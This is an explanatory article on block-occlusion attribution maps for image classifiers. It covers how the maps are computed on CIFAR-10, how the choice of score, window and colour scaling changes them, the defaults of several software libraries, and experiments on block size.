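# Block-occlusion attribution for image classifiers: making the maps, reading them, and their limits as evidence of a model's reasons

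## What a block-occlusion map is and what question it answers

Block occlusion is a method for explaining an image classifier's output for one picture. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or ship. The analyst covers one region of the picture, runs the classifier again, records how much the output changes, and does the same for every other region. Each region is called a block, and the pixels that replace it are called the fill. A block-occlusion map shows the change for each block at that block's position in the picture. The analyst must be able to run the classifier but does not need access to its internals. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify the method as a form of feature attribution, which they define as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from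 the parts of the input.

People who make such a map often want to answer a broader question, such as whether the classifier recognises ships by their hulls or by the water around them. How far the map can settle that question depends on what it measures.

### Scores, probabilities and CIFAR-10

A classifier for ten classes turns an image into ten numbers, one per class. These raw numbers, the logits, can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, read such an output as the amount of evidence for or against a class, and the classifier's decision is the class with the largest one. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits z into probabilities p:

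p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_10))

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and the ten sum to 1. All ten logits enter the denominator, so a class's probability can rise while its own logit stays the same if another class's logit falls. Koop (2021), in lecture slides that reproduce an article by Chris Olah and colleagues, also distinguishes the two, describing logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence.

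The score is whichever of these outputs the analyst chooses to explain. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), on classifiers for very large images, uses the logit, while *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses the probability of the correct class. A third option is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which magnifies differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1.

CIFAR-10 is a convenient dataset for illustrating block-occlusion maps. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. There are 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and neither automobile nor truck includes pickup trucks. Each image consists of 3,072 values, 1,024 each for red, green and blue. According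 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the dataset dates from 2009 and was originally intended for evaluating generative models. It became widely used as a classification benchmark later.

Classifiers have long been very accurate on CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's page lists an early convolutional network with 89% test accuracy, after training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reports 99.50% accuracy for a large vision transformer first trained on 303 million other images. Neither figure shows which properties of the images the classifier uses. A classifier that relied on water to recognize ships could still score highly if most ships in the test set were at sea.

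### How the two main kinds of network take in an image

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have since taken over, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025). The type of network matters here because the same hidden block enters each type differently.

A convolutional network first applies small filters to the image. For a 32 by 32 colour image, Li and colleagues use a filter 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep, which has 75 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the image value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. Moving the filter one pixel at a time gives 28 by 28 positions, so the result is a 28 by 28 grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Six filters produce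 six grids, and the next layer applies its own filters to those grids. If these filters are also 5 by 5, each number in the second layer depends on a 9 by 9 region of the original image. Early filters often come to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes. The final layers combine everything into the ten class scores.

Greying out an 8 by 8 block near the middle of the picture can change 12 by 12 positions in each first-layer grid, or 144 of the 784. At some of those positions, the filter covers both the grey fill and the surrounding picture, so its input includes a border that was not in the original image.

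A vision transformer cuts the image into a fixed grid of patches. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image gives 64 of them, each a list of 48 values. The network multiplies each list by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector to the sequence. In the self-attention layers that follow, each vector can take in information from every other, and the network computes the class scores from the extra vector's final state. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data, whereas a convolutional network has the notion of a neighbourhood built into each layer. An 8 by 8 pixel block that lines up with the patch grid replaces 4 of the 64 patches, and the first layer of self-attention can already pass the change on to the other 60.

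Many papers on occlusion call the blocks "patches". Vision transformers also have patches, but those are part of the model, while the analyst chooses the blocks, so the two grids may not line up.

### The contribution of one block

Write x for the image, f for the score and B for a block. Then

contribution of B = f(x) − f(x with B replaced by the fill)

Samek et al. and Sarpong and Commey both define occlusion by this subtraction. A block's contribution is positive if the score fell when the block was occluded, which means the block had supported the class, and negative if the score rose.

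A made-up example shows the signs and how much the choice of score can matter. A classifier receives a picture of a cat on a leash in front of a plain wall. Its logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes, which gives cat a probability of 0.84. The analyst hides three blocks, one at a time.

| Hidden block | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat | Contribution (probability) | Contribution (cat logit) |
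|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Eyes and ears | 3 | 3 | 0.42 | +0.42 | +2 |
| Wall | 5 | 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Leash | 5 | 1 | 0.93 | −0.09 | 0 |

The eyes and ears supported "cat" on both measures, and the wall made no difference to either. Hiding the leash left the cat logit unchanged but lowered the dog logit, so the probability of cat went up. The leash therefore has a negative value on a map of cat probabilities and is blank on a map of cat logits. Both maps are correct, but they describe different outputs of the same classifier, so a published map is hard to read unless its score is named.

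The definition also includes the fill, because the subtraction compares the original picture with one particular altered picture. Replacing the leash with a grey square may give a different number from blurring it or replacing it with a generated patch of wall.

### Zeiler and Fergus's grey square

The method descends from a short experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). In 2012 a convolutional network had won the ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody could explain in detail why such networks did so well. Zeiler and Fergus trained a modified version of the winning network and tried several ways of looking inside it. They also examined its behaviour from the outside, asking whether it was identifying the object in the picture or just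 using the surrounding context.

To find out, they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. They also recorded the activity in the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. Their figures plot the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. Subtracting each value from the probability for the uncovered image gives a map of contributions.

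They printed three examples. The first shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but its probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the label changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The second shows a car, and its class is "car wheel". The strongest response in the fifth layer was to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. The third shows several objects, and its class is "Afghan hound". The strongest feature map responded to faces, but the class probability depended on the dog.

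The last two examples are a good reason to measure the output rather than a strong response inside the network. The lettering activated a feature map, but the label depended most on a different region. Zeiler and Fergus explain the Afghan hound case by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps at once.

A block's contribution is to the score of a particular class, not to the picture as a whole. In the Pomeranian image, the face block has a large positive contribution to the "pomeranian" score. It presumably has a negative contribution to the probability of "tennis ball", since the classifier ranked that label first only when the face was covered.

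Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". More generally, they concluded that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and is not just using broad scene context. In the course chapter *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) recalls that this was surprising, because before the study it was far from clear that a "dog" classifier would depend on any small portion of an image.

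It is hard to dispute that the network is sensitive to the object in these pictures, but the claim about context is weaker. One square can cover most of a dog's face but only a piece of a lawn or living room, leaving the rest of the background in view. A network that relied on both face and background could therefore produce much the same plot. The wording "not just" allows for this. The plots don't show that the background played no part.

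In a less famous experiment in the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same part of the face in each, and compared how the network's internal features changed. They measured how often the direction of change differed between two dogs, so a low value means that hiding a part, such as the left eye, had a consistent effect. In the fifth layer, the values were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed masks. By the seventh layer, the gap had almost closed (0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random masks, with margins of error larger than the difference). This is some evidence that the network's middle layers respond to eyes in general, across different pictures. But the experiment used only five dogs, and it measured changes in internal features rather than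 in the label.

The sliding square is still in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, lists occlusion as a foundational technique, and *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* uses a version with a 5 by 5 window.

### The output, the image and the criterion

Zeiler and Fergus moved within a few sentences from a drop in probability, to what the network was using in a picture, to how the network works in general. It is an easy slide to make, and it runs together three different questions:

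- What happens to this output if this fill replaces this block?
- Which parts of this image mattered to the prediction?
- What criterion does the classifier apply to images in general?

A block-occlusion map answers the question about the output directly, because the analyst has run the classifier on both pictures and subtracted one score from the other. If the classifier is deterministic, repeating the test with the same block, fill and score will give the same number. The result is causal in a limited sense, since it measures the effect of changing the pixels, but not of changing the scene. Greying out a dog's face is a different intervention from photographing the dog from behind, and the classifier may well respond to the two differently. Sarpong and Commey call the confusion of attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation, and argue that no attribution method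 is free of assumptions.

The question of which parts of the image mattered is vaguer. It may mean which parts the prediction would fail without, which parts would be enough by themselves, or how much of the credit each part deserves, and these questions can have different answers. In the invented example, the wall got a zero. A block gets a zero if it is irrelevant, but also if the block next to it carries the same evidence and remains in view, so the score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

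A classifier's criterion for a class is the property that makes it choose that class across many images. If hiding a block of sky lowers the "airplane" score for one CIFAR-10 picture, the classifier may be responding to blue, to smooth areas of any colour, or to the unbroken outline of a wing against a plain background. The map is consistent with all three, and only tests on other pictures could distinguish between them. Bau lists among the drawbacks of occlusion that it analyses one image at a time and gives nothing that generalises beyond that image. Jiang (2024), in *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation*, makes the same complaint about per-image explanations in general, and responds by pooling statistics from many of them over a whole data set.

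Samek and colleagues describe global methods that search for the input to which a model gives its highest score for a class. This prototype can reveal that the model gives high scores to the wrong features, but it does little to explain why the model assigned a particular picture near the boundary between two classes to one class rather than the other.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures how much a classifier relies on a named concept by hiding the patches that match the concept and comparing the predictions. It reports separate figures for the single image and the model as a whole. The paper's example is a classifier that predicts gender from photographs. If "smiling" has a higher global figure than "baldness" for the class male, the classifier relies more on smiling overall. The order may be reversed for one man's photograph, so a user who wants to explain that result should rank the concepts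 by the figures for that photograph.

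## Computing a map for a 32-by-32 image

Computing a block-occlusion map takes six steps:

1. Choose the class to explain and the score that will stand for it, such as the class's probability.
2. Run the classifier on the original image and record the score.
3. Make a fresh copy of the original and replace one block with the fill.
4. Run the classifier on the copy and record the score of the same class.
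5. Subtract the copy's score from the original's score, and keep the sign.
6. Do the same for every other block, and write each result at its block's place in the image.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the altered copy as

x̄ = x · (1 − m) + f · m

Here x is the original, f is a filler image of the same size, and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the hidden block and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so each pixel of the copy comes from either the original or the filler.

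The analyst has to score every copy for the same class. If hiding a block changes the predicted label from airplane to bird, the analyst still records the airplane score, because subtracting a bird score from an airplane score would mix two quantities. Each copy also has to start from the original image. If earlier blocks stayed covered, each new score would depend on the order in which the analyst covered them.

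### An aeroplane in sixteen blocks

Suppose a CIFAR-style picture shows an aeroplane against a clear sky, with its nose on the left, its tail on the right and one wing reaching down towards the viewer. Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels divide the picture into four rows, A to D from the top, and four columns, 1 to 4 from the left. The fill is grey and the score is the probability of "airplane". All the numbers are invented. To make them easy to check, only the airplane and bird logits change, and the other eight stay at 0.

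| Hidden block | What it shows | Airplane logit | Bird logit | Probability of airplane | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.975 | – |
| A1 | Sky | 6.9 | 3.0 | 0.972 | +0.003 |
| A2 | Sky | 6.9 | 3.0 | 0.972 | +0.003 |
| A3 | Sky | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.975 | 0 |
| A4 | Tip of the tail fin | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.959 | +0.016 |
| B1 | Nose | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.935 | +0.040 |
| B2 | Front of the fuselage | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.897 | +0.078 |
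| B3 | Rear of the fuselage | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.935 | +0.040 |
| B4 | Tail | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.686 | +0.289 |
| C1 | Sky | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.975 | 0 |
| C2 | Wing | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.841 | +0.134 |
| C3 | Wing and engine | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.856 | +0.119 |
| C4 | Sky | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.975 | 0 |
| D1 | Sky | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.975 | 0 |
| D2 | Wing tip | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.986 | −0.011 |
| D3 | Sky | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.975 | 0 |
| D4 | Sky | 7.1 | 3.0 | 0.977 | −0.002 |

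Putting the last column back in place gives the map:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +0.003 | +0.003 | 0 | +0.016 |
| **B** | +0.040 | +0.078 | +0.040 | +0.289 |
| **C** | 0 | +0.134 | +0.119 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | −0.011 | 0 | −0.002 |

The tail has by far the largest contribution, followed by the two wing blocks. The wing tip has a small negative contribution because hiding it lowers the bird logit from 3 to 2. "Airplane" remains the most probable class in all sixteen copies, so no single block is necessary for the label. The map shows which blocks reduce the classifier's confidence when hidden.

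### Counting the passes

A pass is one run of the classifier on one image. Halving the blocks' side length quadruples the number of passes. The counts below leave out the extra pass that each original image needs.

| Side of a block, in pixels | Passes for one image | Passes for the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 640,000 |
| 2 | 256 | 2,560,000 |
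| 1 | 1,024 | 10,240,000 |

Software can send many altered copies through the network in one batch, though this doesn't reduce the number of copies needed. According to MathWorks' documentation for the MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity*, larger batches shorten the computation but use more memory.

For an image this small, computing time rarely rules out any block size, so the choice depends mostly on how block size affects the map.

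### Windows that overlap

The sixteen blocks meet edge to edge, so the map depends on where the grid lines happen to fall. A line through the middle of the tail would have split its effect between two blocks. Many analysts instead slide a window across the image in steps smaller than the window. The length of a step is the stride. For an image W pixels wide, a window w pixels wide and a stride of s, the number of full-size positions along each side is

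(W − w) / s + 1, rounded down.

An 8-by-8 window on a 32-by-32 image has 25 positions per side at stride 1, which makes 625 forward passes. At stride 4 it has 7 per side, or 49 passes.

The number of passes matters more on larger images. Agarwal and Nguyen worked with 224 by 224 pixel images and found it too slow to centre a window on every pixel, which would take 50,176 passes. They instead used a 29 by 29 window at stride 3, which has 66 positions per side and needs 4,356 passes.

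When windows overlap, most pixels lie under several. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch networks, gives each pixel the average of the differences for all the windows that covered it. This averaging spreads a pixel's effect over its neighbours. Suppose that only one pixel, near the middle, matters, and that every window covering it lowers the score by 0.30. With an 8 by 8 window at stride 1, 64 windows cover that pixel, and its average is 0.30. Of the 64 windows that cover its right-hand neighbour, 56 also cover the important pixel, so the neighbour gets 0.26 although it has no effect of its own. Seven pixels to the right, the average is still 0.04. The map therefore shows a smooth peak 15 pixels wide, nearly half the width of the image, around a single important pixel.

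*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to brain recordings using windows that overlap by half, and reports that the overlap reduces abrupt transitions between neighbouring regions. Smoother maps are easier to look at, but averaging the overlapping windows would produce some of that smoothness even if the classifier depended on one isolated point.

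Occlusion code needs a rule for windows that extend past the edge of the picture. With an 8-pixel window and a stride of 5, Captum's last window across a row starts at pixel 25, counting from 0, so only 7 of its 8 columns fit. MATLAB can centre its first window on the top-left corner, which leaves about a quarter of the window inside the picture. Cropped windows hide less, which may cause low values along the border. Corner pixels also have fewer windows to average over. At stride 1 with full-size windows, only one window covers each corner pixel.

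### Choosing the score

The example used probabilities. The logit and the log-odds are the usual alternatives, and the softmax connects all of them. For a class c with logit z_c,

ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − ln(sum of exp(z_j) over all other classes j)

The log-odds, like the probability, therefore depend on the other classes' logits as well as the class's own. The results for five of the sixteen blocks show how much the choice of score matters. The last two columns are for the bird class.

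| Hidden block | Probability | Airplane logit | Log-odds | Airplane logit minus bird logit | Bird logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4, tail | +0.289 | +2.5 | +2.9 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| C2, wing | +0.134 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| C3, wing and engine | +0.119 | +1.5 | +1.9 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| D2, wing tip | −0.011 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| A1, sky | +0.003 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

A map of airplane logits leaves the wing tip blank. More seriously, it can show a contribution from a block that has no effect on the probabilities. If hiding a block lowered all ten logits by 2, every probability would stay the same, but the map would show a contribution of +2.

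Probabilities have a different problem, saturation. A fall in log-odds from 6 to 3 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.953, while a fall from 3 to 0 lowers it from 0.953 to 0.5. The two falls are equal in log-odds, but the second contribution is ten times the first when measured in probability (0.453 against 0.045). For small changes, the probability p changes by about p(1 − p) times the change in log-odds. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.002 at 0.998. A classifier that is almost certain can therefore produce a nearly flat probability map even if several blocks carry a good deal of evidence.

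Because of saturation, comparing probability contributions between pictures can mislead. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, a grey window over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391, a contribution of 0.441 and a fall of 2.0 in log-odds. Hiding the tail in the invented example lowers the log-odds by more, 2.9, but the tail's contribution is only 0.289 because the classifier started out more certain.

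Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes. A drop in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, but few users of a classifier would care about it. Probability is better suited to questions about confidence in the final answer, and log-odds to questions about evidence. An analyst who wants log-odds should compute them from the logits, because a single-precision probability rounds to exactly 1 once its log-odds pass about 17, and converting it back to log-odds then means dividing by zero.

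### Choosing the class, or a pair of classes

Each of the ten classes has its own map, and the wing tip is slightly negative on the "airplane" map but positive on the "bird" map. Analysts usually use the map for either the class that the classifier chose or the correct one. If the classifier calls a ship an airplane, the airplane map shows which blocks supported the error, and the ship map shows which blocks supported the right answer.

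To examine why the classifier chose one class rather than another, the score can be the difference between two logits, such as airplane minus bird. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels, and adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change it. In the example, airplane minus bird gives the wing and the wing-and-engine block the same value, +2.0, although the wing has the higher value under the other airplane scores. It also gives the wing tip its most negative value, −1.0.

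Choosing a different rival class changes the map. The ship logit stays at 0 in every copy, so the airplane-minus-ship map is identical to the airplane-logit map and doesn't show the wing tip. Someone who asks "why airplane?" without naming an alternative gets an answer that combines all nine rivals.

### Turning numbers into colours

Most readers see a map only as a coloured overlay. Turning the map's numbers into that overlay involves several choices, some of which can make a negligible effect look strong.

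The sign of a score is easily lost in plotting or averaging. Captum's plotting function colours absolute values by default, so the tip of the tail fin (+0.016) and the wing tip (−0.011) would have similar shades of pale blue, although one supports "airplane" and the other opposes it. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* also takes absolute values before averaging, so its summary ranks recording channels by how much they matter without showing the direction of their effect.

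The colour scale usually depends on the map being plotted. Captum sorts the absolute values, finds the one at which the running total reaches 98% of their sum, and gives full colour to everything at or above it. For the aeroplane that value is 0.289, the tail's contribution. If every contribution in the map were divided by 1,000, the threshold would become 0.000289, the tail would again get full colour, and the two pictures would be identical. Captum warns that a plot may be misleading, but only if the threshold is below 0.00001, so the scaled-down map would not trigger the warning. The function also leaves out the colour bar unless the user asks for one, and the bar shows the rescaled values. A reader needs the largest contribution, in units of the score, to tell the two maps apart.

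A scale for signed values also needs a fixed colour for zero. *Visualizing Results*, in the documentation of the attribution library Zennit, recommends a symmetric scale, running from minus the largest absolute value to plus that value. If a blue-white-red scale instead runs from the lowest value to the highest, white falls halfway between them, and a mostly positive map can look mostly negative. In the aeroplane map, which runs from −0.011 to +0.289, white would fall at +0.139. The sky would turn deep blue, and the wing, at +0.134, would have a faint blue tint, as if it opposed the class. Only the tail would be red. The symmetric scale fixes this problem, but colours still can't be used to compare magnitudes between images, because Zennit scales each image by its own largest absolute value.

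Smoothing adds detail that nobody measured. Software enlarges a coarse map to lay it over a picture and fills in the values between the measured ones. Agarwal and Nguyen enlarged their 66 by 66 maps to 224 by 224, which gives more than eleven pixels for each measurement. Enlarging the sixteen-block map to 32 by 32 would give 64 pixels for each measurement. Smoothing would turn the tail into a soft red spot with a definite peak and the sky next to it pink, although the measured contribution there is 0. Repeating each value instead keeps the blocks visible, and MATLAB offers both this and smooth interpolation. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* documents a heatmap display that blurs the map by default before laying the colours over the picture.

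Maps of glaucoma classifiers prompted the project that Feng, Lau and Thakoor (2026) report in *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?*. The maps were made by removing encoded features of eye scans rather than pixels, with the glaucoma logit as the score. Their archived records show that some of the displays changed with numerical precision and colour scaling, and they no longer had the underlying numbers or a complete record of the normalisation. They therefore declined to draw any conclusion from the displays about where in the eye the classifiers were sensitive.

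### Settings in software libraries

The main libraries all hide regions and record the output, but their default settings differ widely. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* and XAITK's *SlidingWindowStack* document general-purpose versions, while MONAI is for medical images. The table lists MONAI's defaults from before version 1.0.

| Library | Default window | Default stride | Default fill | Consequence for a 32 by 32 image |
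|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | None; the user must choose | 1 | 0 | 625 passes with an 8 by 8 window |
| MathWorks | 20% of the image's size | 10% of the image's size | Mean of each colour channel | 6 by 6 window, stride 3 |
| Xplique | 3 by 3 | 3 | 0 | About 100 passes |
| MONAI | 15 by 15 | 1 | Mean of the image | 1,024 passes per colour channel |
| XAITK | 50 by 50 | 20 | Set by the user | Window larger than the image |

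A fill of 0 means black if the network takes raw pixel values, but the average colour if the program has first subtracted the mean from the image. MATLAB's defaults are a 6-pixel window and a stride of 3 pixels. If the user allows only full-size windows, the last one stops two pixels short of the right and bottom edges, so those strips are never hidden.

The older MONAI code covers one colour channel at a time by default, so a "hidden" block keeps two of its three channels, and a full map takes 3,072 passes. In Captum, the user sets this through the window's shape. A 3 by 8 by 8 window covers all three channels at once, and a 1 by 8 by 8 window covers one.

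The libraries also differ in what they return. In MATLAB the user normally selects an output of the softmax layer, so the map shows drops in probability, and positive values mark support. Xplique's formula uses the logit. Captum computes the change in whatever output the user's function returns. The older MONAI code returns the score that remains after each block is covered, without subtracting it from the original score, so the lowest values mark the most important regions. On that map the aeroplane's tail would read 0.686 and most of the sky 0.975, and a reader who expected contributions would conclude that the classifier relied on the sky. The code records the network's raw output, which is a logit if the network has no softmax at the end, although MONAI's documentation describes these values as probabilities.

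Naming the library doesn't specify the settings, because defaults change between versions. MONAI replaced the stride with an "overlap" setting in version 1.0, and the later code defaults to a 16 by 16 window, an overlap of 0.25 and a fill mode called "gaussian".

### The settings of one CIFAR-10 experiment

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* reports most of the details needed to reproduce its maps. Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte trained networks under pressure to use fewer layers or fewer channels, then asked whether the smaller networks relied on different parts of the image. They moved a 5 by 5 occluding window across each image at stride 1 and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, which takes 784 passes per image. They then gave each pixel the average probability over all the windows that contained it.

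How they altered the pixels explains more about the maps than the window size does. They added slight random noise to the normalised pixel values in the window and clipped the results to between 0 and 1, rather than painting the window grey. On that scale 0 is the average colour, so every pixel darker than average became average, while moderately bright pixels hardly changed. They accurately call this a partial occlusion. A low value over a bright sky may therefore mean only that the window left the sky almost intact.

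The networks also add random noise to their internal activity during evaluation as well as training, so two passes on the same picture can give different scores, and a very small contribution may be only noise.

The team compared networks by the entropy of their maps, a measure of spread that is highest when all pixels have equal values. Entropy requires non-negative values that sum to 1, so they shifted each map upwards and rescaled it. Applied to the sixteen-block map, the shift adds 0.011 to every block, so the eight sky blocks hold about 10% of the total even though their measured contributions add up to only 0.004. Rescaling also discards the size of the effects, so a map whose contributions were all a thousand times smaller would have the same entropy.

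Networks under strong pressure to use few layers had maps spread across the picture, while the maps of less constrained networks concentrated on parts such as a dog's face. Pressure to limit the number of channels also made the maps more spread out, and both kinds of pressure lowered accuracy. Among equally accurate networks, the maps of shallower ones were only slightly more spread out, and the team left a more controlled test to future work.

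## Choosing the block size

Bigger blocks locate the evidence less precisely. They can also make a blank area look important, or give two important neighbouring areas a joint value well below the sum of their separate values. A few lines of algebra explain these last two effects.

### Merging two blocks

Let A and B be neighbouring blocks in a picture x, and let f be the score. Hiding them separately gives the contributions f(x) − f(without A) and f(x) − f(without B). Hiding them as one larger block gives f(x) − f(without both). The link between these numbers is the interaction of the two blocks:

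I = f(x) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without both)

contribution of the merged block = contribution of A + contribution of B − I

The second line follows because the two separate contributions add up to 2f(x) − f(without A) − f(without B), and subtracting I from that sum leaves f(x) − f(without both).

If I is 0, merging two blocks simply adds their values. A linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the products, has I = 0 for every pair of blocks, so block size affects only the sharpness of its maps. Neural networks are not linear, and I can be large in either direction. Take a score that is 1 when the classifier recognises the object and 0 when it doesn't:

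| Case | f(x) | Without A | Without B | Without both | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | I | Merged block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either block suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both blocks are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

Suppose small blocks A and B each cover one ear of a cat, and a merged block covers both. If one ear is enough for the classification, the map with small blocks shows 0 at both ears, while the map with the merged block shows 1. If both ears are necessary, A and B each have a value of 1, which adds up to 2 even though the score can fall by only 1.

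The merged block has the same value in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from a coarse map whether the evidence was duplicated or each half was necessary. On a fine map, the duplicated ears look the same as background. An analyst who runs both sizes can tell the cases apart, since I is the sum of the two small blocks' values minus the merged block's value.

The choice of score can also produce an interaction. In the invented aeroplane picture, hiding the wing (C2) lowered the airplane logit by 2.0, and hiding the wing and engine (C3) lowered it by 1.5. The contributions in probability were 0.134 and 0.119, a total of 0.253. Suppose hiding both blocks lowers the airplane logit by exactly 3.5 and raises the bird logit by 0.5, as hiding C3 alone does. The probability of "airplane" then falls from 0.975 to 0.446, a contribution of 0.529. The interaction is 0 in logits and −0.276 in probability.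 The two blocks are not redundant in the logits, so the interaction in probability comes entirely from saturation. On a probability map of a confident prediction, a change of block size can therefore have a large effect even if the blocks' effects on the logits are additive.

### The effects that a block's value includes

The same accounting works for individual pixels. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) splits a network's output into two kinds of effect. An independent effect comes from one input and does not depend on the others. An interaction effect comes from a group of inputs together and disappears when any of them is hidden.

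Their toy example is a classifier for study rooms whose score is

3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present the score is 5. Hiding the book removes everything, so its contribution is 5. Hiding the desk removes only the interaction and costs 2, and so does hiding the lamp. The three contributions add up to 9, because occlusion counts the 2 points of interaction once for every object involved. (The Shapley value, another attribution method, would split them equally between the three.) If the desk and the lamp fall in the same block, that block has a value of 2, not 4.

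Their theorem for blocks makes this general. Start from a picture in which every pixel has the fill value. Write ψ(i) for the independent effect of pixel i, and J(S) for the interaction effect of a group of pixels S. Then

contribution of a block = the sum of ψ(i) over all pixels i in the block + the sum of J(S) over all groups S with at least one pixel in the block

The second sum includes interactions between the block and pixels outside it, so the value of a block over a dog's nose depends partly on the eyes, even if they lie in other blocks. Enlarging the block brings in more independent effects and more interactions. The theorem also explains the merging formula. The term I is the sum of J(S) over all groups S with pixels in both A and B. Adding the two separate contributions counts these groups twice, while the merged block counts them once. When either ear suffices, each ear has an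 independent effect of 1 and the pair has an interaction effect of −1, so each ear's value on the fine map is 1 − 1 = 0.

A map usually gives every pixel in a block the value of the whole block. Deng and colleagues point out that this can credit a pixel for an interaction it has no part in. Larger blocks make this more common.

An earlier theorem, from *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), breaks down the same number starting from the original picture rather than the filled one. Pixels outside the block keep their values, so their terms vanish, and the formula contains only the block's independent effects and the interactions inside it. The surroundings still affect the result, because the formula's derivatives depend on what is visible around the block. "Interaction" means something different in each theorem, so a claim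 about whether a block's value includes interactions with the outside needs to specify the starting picture.

Both papers use Taylor expansions, which require smooth functions. Many networks have kinks, so the papers reason from smooth approximations to them. This is a minor worry for the 2023 theorem, because the paper proves that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that can be computed from the scores of partly hidden pictures alone, without derivatives.

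### Two tennis balls

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran the most direct experiment on block size in *SAM*, a study of how much attribution maps change with settings that users often pick by trial and error. To test sliding squares, they made two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each showing a tennis ball on an empty background. The ball was 19 pixels across in one picture and 84 in the other. They ran squares 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide over both. The ball was the only evidence available, which isn't the case in photographs.

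For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the square and became larger than the ball, because a square p pixels wide touches an object w pixels wide at w + p − 1 positions along each axis. For a 19-pixel ball, that is 23 positions with the smallest square and 71 with the largest, nearly four times the ball's width.

For the large ball, the maps were blank at 5, 17 and 29 pixels. A 29-pixel square covers about 15% of the ball's disc, and the remaining 85% was evidently enough for the classifier. As in the "either block suffices" case, but on a larger scale, every small piece of the ball has a value near 0, although hiding all of them would leave nothing to recognise. Someone who saw only those three maps might conclude that the ball didn't matter.

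A photograph in which a white fence filled most of the frame gave the same result. Even the 53-pixel square, which covers less than 6% of the picture, barely changed the probability, so the map was close to zero throughout.

### Sizes from 5 to 53 pixels on photographs

For the main experiment, Bansal and colleagues drew 1,735 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation images that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two were standard convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and the other two were "robust" versions of the same networks, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels. The stride was 3 throughout, and the score was the probability of the class.

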